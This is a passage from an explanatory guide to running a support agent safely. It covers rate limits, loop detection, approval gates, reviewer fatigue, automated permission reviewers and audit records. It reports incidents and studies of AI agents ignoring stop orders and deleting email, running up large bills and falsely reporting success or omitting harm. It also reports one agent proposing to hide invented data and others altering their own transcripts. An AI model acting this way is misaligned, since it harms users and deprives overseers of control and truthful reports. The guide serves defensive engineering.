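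If nobody checks for eight hours overnight, the same bucket allows 5 + 80 = 85 refunds, or $3,400. Keeping the loss to $400 would require a refill of less than one refund an hour, which would block ordinary work. The shop can instead shorten D by alerting somebody as soon as the bucket is empty. At one refund a second, the bucket empties in about five seconds, and the rest of D is the time a person takes to respond.

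The refill rate should match the normal number of refunds, not the number of tickets. If the agent misread the refund policy and refunded every customer, it would make 25 refunds an hour, because tickets arrive at that rate. The first bucket gains 30 permits an hour, so it would never run out. The second would be empty after 20 minutes.

A slower mistake would still get through. Four wrong refunds an hour, on top of five correct ones, would stay within the second limit and cost the shop $3,840 a day. A separate daily cap of $6,000, a quarter above the usual daily total, would stop the refunds only after about 17 hours. Rate limits work best against sudden faults, so the shop also needs to find slower ones by checking a sample of refunds.

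### Where to count

| Separate count for each | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | An agent that repeats a step on one problem | The same mistake spread over many tickets |
| Customer record | Repeated refunds to one customer | A fraudster with many accounts |
| Agent | One faulty copy of the agent | Many copies, each within its own limit |
| Clerk for whom agents act | All the agents working for one clerk | The same fault in other clerks' agents |
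| None: one count for all agents | A total that is too high | Which agent is at fault |

Limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the total unless the number of agents is also limited. If the shop runs 20 copies of the agent, each with its own ten-permit bucket, they can make 20 × 25 = 500 refunds in 30 minutes and lose $20,000. Starting another 20 copies to clear a backlog would double the possible loss without anyone changing a limit. The shop therefore needs one shared bucket as well. Its software has to check for a permit and remove it in a single database step, or two copies could both use the last permit.

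When an agent can start other agents, it is harder to predict how much they will change in total. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends limiting both fan-out, the number of agents or tools that one request may start, and depth, the number of levels. Even if each agent may start only five others, to a depth of three levels, one request can produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 more agents. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) gives an unconfirmed account of a coding agent that had no spending cap and started 826 further tasks from one prompt.

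### Waiting and retrying

A web service that receives too many requests rejects the excess with a 429 error, which often includes how long the harness should wait before retrying.

If the error gives no waiting time, the harness can use exponential backoff, which doubles the longest possible wait after each failure:

wait after failure n = a random time between 0 and base × 2ⁿ⁻¹

With a base of one second, the harness waits a random time of up to one second after the first failure, up to two after the second and up to four after the third. Engineers normally cap both the wait and the number of attempts. The randomness matters when an overloaded service refuses 20 agents at once. If they all waited exactly one second, they would return together and overload it again.

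Software that monitors all the agents' traffic can slow them down before the service starts refusing requests. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a proxy, a program through which many agents send their requests to a model. The proxy reads the remaining allowance from the service's replies and, by default, pauses agents when about 10% of the limit is left. It also adjusts how many requests run at once with the method that internet connections use to control congestion, raising the number in small steps while replies are fast and cutting it sharply when they slow down.

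Retries multiply when several layers of software retry the same request. Suppose the payment library tries each request three times, the refund tool calls the library three times, and the harness runs the tool three times. One refund can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If the model also tries three times, the total is 81. An idempotency key keeps the customer from receiving multiple refunds, but the service still has to handle the extra calls when it is already struggling. The shop should let one layer retry and have the others pass the error on.

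### Agents that don't stop

If the model never produces a final answer, something else has to stop the agent's tool calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches an agent's code for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. The program found 74 suspected cases in 6,549 public projects, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

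That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the search covered only loops that are visible in the code. An agent can also get stuck in a loop because the model keeps choosing useless steps. On the other hand, a loop that could run forever may never have done so in practice.

One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output." and asked again, with no limit on attempts. Each retry made the conversation longer and so more expensive to process. Unlimited retries after an error were the most common kind of loop, with 17 cases.

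The popular toolkits for building agents offer step limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Suppose the shop has one agent that drafts an email in at most 20 steps and another that sends back any draft it finds unsatisfactory. The step count restarts with each draft, so the two agents can continue indefinitely. The shop also needs to limit the number of drafts, because Hou and colleagues stress that a limit works only if it covers the whole loop.

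Loop detection can stop an agent sooner than a step limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests turning each call's tool name and inputs into a hash and comparing it with the hashes of recent calls:

loop detected if call i and call j have the same hash, and j comes at most W calls after i

Taken literally, this rule would stop a careful agent that looks up an order, refunds it and looks it up again to check the result, because it has made the same call twice. The shop could instead stop the agent only after three identical calls with identical results. That would still miss an agent that rewords an email on every attempt, so the guide also recommends checking whether anything has changed in the last few steps.

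### Budgets for steps and spending

A budget limits how much an agent can use or risk in one task. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives agents that manage computer networks separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful write. Separate budgets are useful because an agent can spend a lot of money on a few calls, or make hundreds of cheap ones without finishing the task.

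The count has to come from outside the agent. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, uses a proxy that counts every request to the model and blocks any that would exceed the limit. The proxy doesn't rely on the number of turns the agent's software reports, because one turn may involve several requests.

Warning the agent before its budget runs out can help it finish. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested this on 217 questions that tended to send an agent into loops. The agent had 125 steps, and in one version of the test it received warnings once it had used 65% of them. With warnings, the number of runs that ended with no answer fell from 32 to zero, correct answers rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and the agent used about 12% less text.

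The benefit probably depends on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got stuck in loops while Claude Opus 4.6 finished every run on the study's five benchmarks. Handling tickets also differs from answering questions about videos, so the benefit may not carry over. But a warning takes little effort to add and could prompt the support agent to pass a difficult ticket to a clerk while it still has enough steps left to explain the problem.

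### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker blocks further calls to a service after too many failures, giving the service time to recover. After a pause, it lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, normal work resumes. Otherwise, the pause starts again.

The shop can use the same idea when every call succeeds but the pattern of calls looks wrong. The thresholds below are examples:

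| Signal | Possible cause | What the breaker stops |
|---|---|---|
| Five payment errors in a row | The payment service is down | All refunds, until a trial call succeeds |
| Refunds on 15 of the last 25 tickets, when five is normal | A misread policy or a wave of fraud | All refunds |
| Clerks reverse three address changes in an hour | The agent misunderstands a field | All address changes |
| The same call returns the same result three times | A loop | Work on that ticket |
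| The agent uses its last step or dollar | A loop or an unusually hard ticket | Work on that ticket |

Only the first breaker should reset itself, because a trial call can show that the payment service is working again. A person should find the cause before resetting the others, because a successful refund doesn't show that the customer was owed one.

A breaker also stops an agent from piling repairs on top of its first mistake. The engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns of this in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), which describes an agent that restarts an unhealthy service and then keeps acting.

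### Runaway bills

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report on corporate AI risks in which Mandiant, Google's security company, describes one such loop. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial company used an agent to correct irregularities in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which also disrupted live transactions. The $50,000 bill works out to about $3.30 per call, so a cap of 500 calls would have kept it below $1,700.

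In another case, somebody gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose to use five very large servers, then created duplicates by repeatedly running its setup instructions. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged $6,531.30 to their card. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the scan.

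A spending alert would have come too late because, according to InfoQ, Amazon's budget tools depend on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. Amazon's activity log records the start of a new server within minutes, so watching the log instead of the bill shortens D in the token bucket formula from up to a day to a few minutes. A rule that forbids large servers would have prevented most of the expense without anyone watching.

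Even a spending cap may not be a firm limit. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a consultant whose bill passed a $1,400 cap overnight. An attacker with a leaked key, not an agent, had sent more than 60,000 requests, but an agent in a loop could also exceed a cap that takes effect late. The shop should deduct each refund from its own allowance before sending the request, rather than wait for the payment company's statement.

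The evidence on runaway agents is thin. In one popular story, agents talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) describes four agents, but RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes two. The security company Cyera collected 137 incidents of real damage by agents, but its report, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 10 of them as financial harm in a chart and 19 in the text.

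### Agent traffic and overloaded services

Service operators have published few measurements that separate agents' traffic from people's. GitHub, which stores and manages software projects, has blamed agents for months of poor reliability. Figures that Gergely obtained for *The Pulse* show that its load grew about 3.5 times in two years. In October 2025, GitHub began work on increasing its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its current scale. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, listed retries among the things that turn a small slowdown into a large one.

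The 3.5 figure covers all traffic, so it doesn't show how much came from agents. Gergely also doubts that agents explain the outages, since other companies with growing agent traffic have coped better, and GitHub was moving to new data centres at the time. In August 2026 GitHub had another outage, which lasted almost eight hours. GitHub attributed it to a new peak in traffic and a misconfigured rule for adding capacity, in an explanation quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026). The peak doesn't show how much of the traffic came from agents either. Agents have probably added to the load, but the public figures can't separate their effect from that of GitHub's own engineering.

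### When limits block good work

Legitimate work can also arrive in bursts. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, 60 customers may ask for refunds at once. With a full bucket of 10 permits and a refill of 30 an hour, the last customer waits 100 minutes. With the stricter bucket of 5 permits and a refill of 10 an hour, the wait is five and a half hours. The shop can reduce the inconvenience by queuing the refunds and letting a manager raise the limit for that day. A fraudster could also deliberately delay refunds by using up the shared allowance with false claims, which is another reason to have a limit for each customer.

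Budgets that are too small stop tasks the agent would have completed. *AGIBenchmark* had to raise two limits on the length of the model's output after they cut off successful work in early trials. The shop can spend a week logging what a new limit would have blocked, then adjust the limit before enforcing it.

When a limit stops the agent halfway through a task, a customer may have a refund but no email. The harness can avoid most such cases by reserving enough steps, money and messages for the whole ticket before the first write. When the agent exceeds a general limit, the harness should normally let it finish the current ticket but not start another. If the harness has to stop the agent immediately, it should save a list of the completed steps so that a clerk can finish or undo the task. Corrections need a small separate allowance, so that a limit that stops the agent after 25 wrong address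 changes doesn't also prevent the shop's software from restoring the old addresses.

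## Deciding which actions wait for a person's approval

Rate limits apply equally to correct and wrong refunds. If an action is large or hard to undo, the shop may want a person to decide whether it goes ahead. The easiest way to arrange this is to instruct the agent to ask first. Such an instruction can fail, as a specialist in AI safety found in February 2026.

### The OpenClaw email deletion

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted more than 200 of her emails, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to sort her email. Fortune (2026) reports that it had worked for weeks in a test inbox. According to her post, which Willison quotes, she then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to".

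The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation to save space, and the agent lost Yue's instruction. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

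Her request to wait and her orders to stop were all text in a conversation, so they worked only if the model still had them and acted on them. Zhong and colleagues found that a coding agent lost an instruction through compaction in 28 of 290 reports. A better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has, but it may still ask before a mass deletion. In Wang and colleagues' replication of Yue's case, GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 30 repeated sessions. The shop can be more certain that the agent will wait or stop if it builds both the approval gate and the stop switch into the harness, where compaction doesn't affect them.

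### How a gate holds an action

Suppose the agent requests a $4,000 refund, and the shop's rules or a risk formula like Pan and Hou's require a person's approval. A working gate handles the request like this:

1. Hold the request. The harness saves the tool's name, the exact inputs, the ticket and the idempotency key, and sets a time at which the request expires. It sends nothing to the payment service.
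2. Let other work continue. The harness tells the agent that the refund is waiting and that no money has moved. The agent can then work on other tickets, and it has no reason to tell the customer that the refund has gone out.
3. Show the consequences. Software fills in the reviewer's page from the saved request and the shop's own records: "This pays $4,000 to customer 123. The carrier reports that the parcel arrived on 3 May. The shop can't take the money back."
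4. Record the decision. If nobody answers before the request expires, the harness treats the silence as a refusal.
5. Check again. The order may have changed while the request was waiting, and the agent may have used up its allowance.
6. Execute the saved request, once. The harness doesn't ask the model to write it again, because the model might change the amount.

At step 4, the reviewer needs separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out an entire approach, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to refund $4,000 might try two refunds of $2,000.

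An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that ties each approval to one session, one action, one tool and its exact inputs, so approval for an email to Alice doesn't cover a different recipient or a reworded message. Approval of a tool should likewise cover only the version the user saw. Wang and colleagues replicated an attack in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. When the harness stored the approval under the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When it tied the approval to a hash of the tool's description and checked the hash at every call, harm occurred in none of 16 sessions.

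The approval page also needs a login that the agent can't use, or an agent with a web browser could approve its own requests.

### What confirmation achieved in the ROGUE-AI replications

Wang and colleagues tested several defences on their replications of real incidents. They took the defences from the incident reports or from vendors' later fixes. They also adapted the hazard to try to get around some of the defences.

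| Defence | Example | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of five models | With the adapted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | A rule in its general instructions | 0–28% | None for three models, all 3 sessions for the other two |
| Checks in the tools | Spending caps and narrow credentials | 2–5% | 10–43% |
| Tracking where data came from | Blocking private data from leaving | 0% | 0–17% |
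| Confirmation by a simulated user | Asking before a payment | 0 of 27 sessions for every model | Not tested |

Confirmation looks very effective compared with the harm rates of 18% to 33% without any defence. The sample is small, so a model that did harm in one session out of ten could still complete 27 sessions without doing any. But none of the five models did harm, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

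GPT-5.6-luna seemed less useful with confirmation, finishing 7 of its 27 confirmed tasks (26%) compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. The researchers suggest that it may have stopped at the confirmation, or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation (63% to 81%) than without it (51% to 66%). The two sets of tasks differed, so these figures don't show that confirmation helped those models, but they do suggest that requiring confirmation needn't prevent an agent from finishing its work.

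The more serious limitation is that the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for. It never got tired or clicked "yes" to clear a queue, so the experiment shows what an approval gate can do with an ideal reviewer.

### How carefully people review requests

In April 2026, 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems asked a person for approval while the agent worked, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). Wang, Li and Tian argue that people are indispensable because only users know what they want, but that frequent requests turn them into "OK-button machines."

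In August 2026 Yan tested how well people supervise an AI assistant. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, oversaw the assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

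One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had allowed eight actions in advance, and each participant decided on the other ten. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
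|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request, and they then usually agreed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without affecting any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

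The people asked to approve each action also let 40% of the overreaching actions through. In the group with automated review, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Even a reviewer that catches every overreaching action therefore offers limited protection if the person it refers them to tends to approve requests.

Some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass, but Yan counted anything outside the assigned tasks as overreach. No real money was at stake, and a clerk applying a written refund policy has a clearer standard than the participants did. The design also can't show why people with standing rules approved more. Yan recruited extra participants for that group after random assignment had ended, though the difference was similar, at 25.0 points, among those who joined before it ended.

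Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

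The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers may be more careful with real projects. But in ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so reviewers rarely have a reason to refuse one, and we can't tell from the approval rate how many dangerous requests get through.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

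Zhong and colleagues identified poor review as a cause in 105 of their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of approval requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that file to run.

### Ninety refunds a day

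On a day when 15% of the shop's 600 tickets need a refund, requiring a clerk to approve every refund creates 90 approvals, which take 90 minutes at one minute each. The shop could spare that time, since clerks would need 100 hours to handle all 600 tickets themselves, but the approvals would bring little benefit.

The value of holding an action for approval is roughly:

value = chance that the action is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × loss avoided

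Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong. On a $40 refund, a reviewer who notices every mistake saves an average of 1% × 100% × $40 = $0.40 per approval, which is what a minute of a clerk's time costs at $24 an hour. A reviewer who notices only 13.6% of mistakes, like Anthropic's testers, saves about five cents. On a $4,000 refund, the same reviewer saves $5.44, far more than the minute costs.

Routine approvals also make the important ones less effective. If a clerk's chance of noticing a mistake falls from 17% to 5% during a long series of requests, the value of reviewing the $4,000 refund falls from $6.80 to $2. The shop should therefore let small refunds run within the rate limits and the tool's checks, and hold only the large ones for approval. If two of the 90 refunds exceed $100, the clerk can spend several minutes on each.

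The threshold should count total dollars, as the rate limits do, but for each order. A request for the account details combined with a new email address should also wait for a clerk's approval, even though it involves no payment.

Thresholds work better than Yan's standing rules in one respect, because they settle most cases in advance. Yan's participants had to choose one answer for all spending. With thresholds, a manager can allow refunds below $100, require approval for larger ones and forbid refunds to a new bank account.

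Programmers often click "always allow", which is a riskier way to reduce the number of requests they review. Wang, Li and Tian point out that each click silently widens what the agent may do, and that the systems they examined have no principled way to narrow it again. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If a clerk has approved 30 refunds in a row, the harness could suggest a rule to the manager but shouldn't create one itself.

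### Showing what an approval will do

A clerk with only a few decisions to make has time to read more than a tool's name and an amount. Hossain and colleagues tested how much the extra information helps. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Twenty volunteers used each version of the approval page.

| What the page showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
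|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the researchers' example of the file for an outside auditor, the reviewer can read in the summary that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, and no longer has to work that out from the log.

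Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The summary may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points between the last two rows is uncertain, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers wrongly approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps when they saw the full log, and the same number when they saw the summary. They also saw far more bad requests than a shop clerk would. A clerk who meets one wrong refund in a hundred may be much less alert, however good the page is.

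Every fact on the page where a person reviews an agent's request has to come from software that recorded what happened. If the agent wrote the summary, it could repeat the mistake that led to the request.

### Approving plans and checking samples

The shop could also ask for approval less often but at a better moment, such as when the agent has a plan and hasn't started work. Claude Code sometimes does this, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous ones, because they may reject many as a matter of taste.

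For a complicated ticket, the plan might be to replace an address, refund $400 and send one email. The clerk makes one decision instead of three and can see how the steps fit together. The harness has to save the approved actions with their inputs and refuse any others, because otherwise the agent could change its plan after approval. A plan can also cover many tickets. If a courier loses a van with 60 parcels, a manager can check the list of orders and approve all the refunds together.

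Reviewing finished work before releasing it has a similar advantage. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them as a batch. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with ordinary approvals, and needed fewer decisions from the user. The method suits changes the shop can keep as drafts, such as new help-page text, but it suits refunds only if customers can wait for the review.

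Small refunds that run without approval still need some checking, which the shop can do by sampling. If a share p of refunds is wrong and a clerk carefully checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the agent has misread the policy and 5% of its refunds are wrong. A clerk who checks ten refunds a day has a 40% chance of finding a mistake on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If only 1% of refunds are wrong, the chance within five days falls to 39%, so the shop would need a larger sample or more days. Ten careful checks at five minutes each take 50 minutes, which is less time than 90 hurried approvals take. Sampling won't stop most individual errors, but it finds faults that build up slowly enough to stay within the rate limits.

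Sampling can also measure how well reviewers catch bad requests. The shop could occasionally add a clearly wrong request that the harness will never execute, as Anthropic did in its study. If clerks approve it, the gate protects the shop less than its managers think. The shop should tell clerks that it runs such tests, but not when.

### Automated reviewers

None of the systems that Wang, Li and Tian examined in April 2026 relied only on a language model to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that it built the feature because of approval fatigue. In this mode, a separate language model checks each proposed action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent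 tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve actions.

In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its accuracy didn't decline as sessions got longer. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so having a tired person check everything after it would have added very little.

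An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. It gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as cleaning up old files without being told which ones. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. This was partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits at all, but even among the 160 actions that reached the reviewing model, the model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones.

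| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first figures, from ordinary use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues' ambiguous jobs | 81% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic's planted commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The tests used different actions, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the reviewer improved. Work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, directly compared the reviewer's performance before and after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting, and the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic sells the product and designed most of the favourable tests, but its main result fits independent evidence that people review long series of requests badly.

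Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. At the first row's rates, the reviewer would catch 83 of the wrong actions and block about 40 legitimate ones. At the second row's rates, it would catch 19 and block about 1,960.

Support tickets are often ambiguous. A customer who writes "please sort this out" may want a refund, a replacement or an apology. A reviewer model may recognise dangerous commands but lack information about the shop's refund policy. Before relying on a reviewer, the shop can test it on past refunds, including those that clerks later reversed. Customers can also try to deceive the reviewer. Wang, Li and Tian warn that text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model that checks it. The reviewer should therefore compare each claim in the ticket with the order and delivery records.

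A sensible arrangement would have ordinary software enforce the fixed limits, the automated reviewer check what remains, and a clerk decide the few large or unclear cases. Some requests should never reach the clerk. Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders. Exporting the shop's customer list should be blocked in the same way, because participants in Yan's study often approved what the automated reviewer sent them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

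### Agents that leave the checking to others

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can be less careful than a single agent. So even if one model can review an agent's work, the shop can't assume that several agents will check one another.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the invented patient records, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

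Programs from the teams caught a smaller share of cases than programs from single agents. The difference was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so stronger models don't always make worse teams.

The researchers then added approval gates, which required a reviewing agent to approve each part of the program before its author could mark it as finished. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

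Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also observe in groups where each person expects someone else to act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harm. When they did notice a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

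All five models came from Anthropic, and writing a medical program is different from answering tickets. But the shop could easily divide work in a similar way, with one agent reading the ticket, another issuing the refund and a third writing the email. Each could do its own part correctly while none checked whether the customer was owed a refund. If the shop uses such a team, it should assign one agent to check the whole ticket against written refund rules, and have the harness hold the refund until that check is complete.

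## Keeping a record of what the agent did

A clerk can usually explain why a refund went out if a manager asks a week later. To answer the same question about an agent, the shop needs an audit trail, a protected record of the agent's actions. The chat transcripts that the shop probably already stores are a poor substitute.

### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Agents often report success after something has gone wrong. In the main experiment in LIMBO, the simulated company used to test retries, agents caused at least one duplicate in 1,279 episodes. Li found that they reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes. In 80%, they also listed nothing as uncertain, although the final report had a place to list uncertainties.

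Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their replications of real incidents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). The agents weren't necessarily hiding the harm, since an agent can't report wiping a live database if it never noticed doing so.

Hua and colleagues report that, during training, OpenAI observed an agent write a task summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user.

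An agent may also tamper with the transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua and colleagues also cite a METR investigation that found some of the agents had researched ways to alter their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had changed what their tool calls returned. A support agent has far less reason to do this, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to the shop. The shop should still keep its records where the agent can't edit them.

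Even an accurate transcript leaves out much of what an investigator needs. When an agent issues a refund, for example, the transcript contains the model's request but usually not the credential the harness attached, the version of the refund policy in force or the balance before the payment.

### One complete record

A customer reports that one $40 item is missing from order 5521, which came to $120, and the agent refunds it. A complete record of the refund could look like this:

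| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | Task 88412, shared by every step on this ticket | Harness |
| Agent and version | Support agent 3.2, with the exact model version and version 14 of its general instructions | Harness |
| Acting for | Clerk 17, on a ticket from customer 123 | Authorization server (clerk) and the shop's login system (customer) |
| Permission | Token 9031: refunds up to $100, customer 123 only, valid from 14:00 to 14:10 | Authorization server |
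| Policy applied | Refund policy version 7, rule for refunds below $100: allowed | The software that checks the policy |
| Approver | None required | Approval gate |
| Exact parameters | Refund $40 for item 2 of order 5521 to the original card | Harness, copied from the request it sent |
| Idempotency key | 7f3a90c2 | Refund tool |
| State before | $120 paid, $0 refunded | Payment service |
| Service response | Success, refund number 20418 | Payment service |
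| State after | $120 paid, $40 refunded | Payment service, in answer to a read-back |
| Time | 12 May 2026, sent 14:03:12, answered 14:03:13 | Harness and payment service |
| Information used | The ticket, and the full result of an order lookup at 14:02:51 | Harness |
| Stated reason | "One item missing from the parcel" | Model |

The model writes only the last field, and the shop should label it as the model's own account. The model chose the $40, but the harness records the amount actually sent, which could differ if the refund tool confused dollars with cents. If the model also filled in the approver, a customer could write "your supervisor has already approved this" and the model might record that claim as an approval.

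Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, recommends in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that the software applying the policy also record each decision, with the policy's version and any approval it required. Goli adds that when a request is blocked, the agent shouldn't try another route without anyone seeing the change. The shop should therefore record refused calls too, since three refused attempts to open account 132 may be the first sign of a fraudster.

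The harness should write the request to the log before sending it and add the response as a second entry. If the harness crashes between the two entries, the first one shows that a refund may have gone out.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented example to show why it matters which system records an approval. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own chat interface wrote a confirmation to the agent's log. The authorization server issues the approvals that count under the firm's policy, and its complete log has no approval for that email. The email therefore broke the policy, even though somebody may have clicked "yes" in the chat.

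The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft standard on agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the requested action but not details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A shop that recorded only the minimum might know that the agent issued a refund but not whether it was for $40 or $4,000.

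Separate fields also make it easier for software to find violations. Hua and colleagues' system checks recorded actions against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. Across three sets of test tasks, it found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Many of the violations it missed depended on facts that appeared only in ordinary sentences, such as a user's consent. When the researchers changed the harness to record these facts as separate fields, the share rose to 79.8%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

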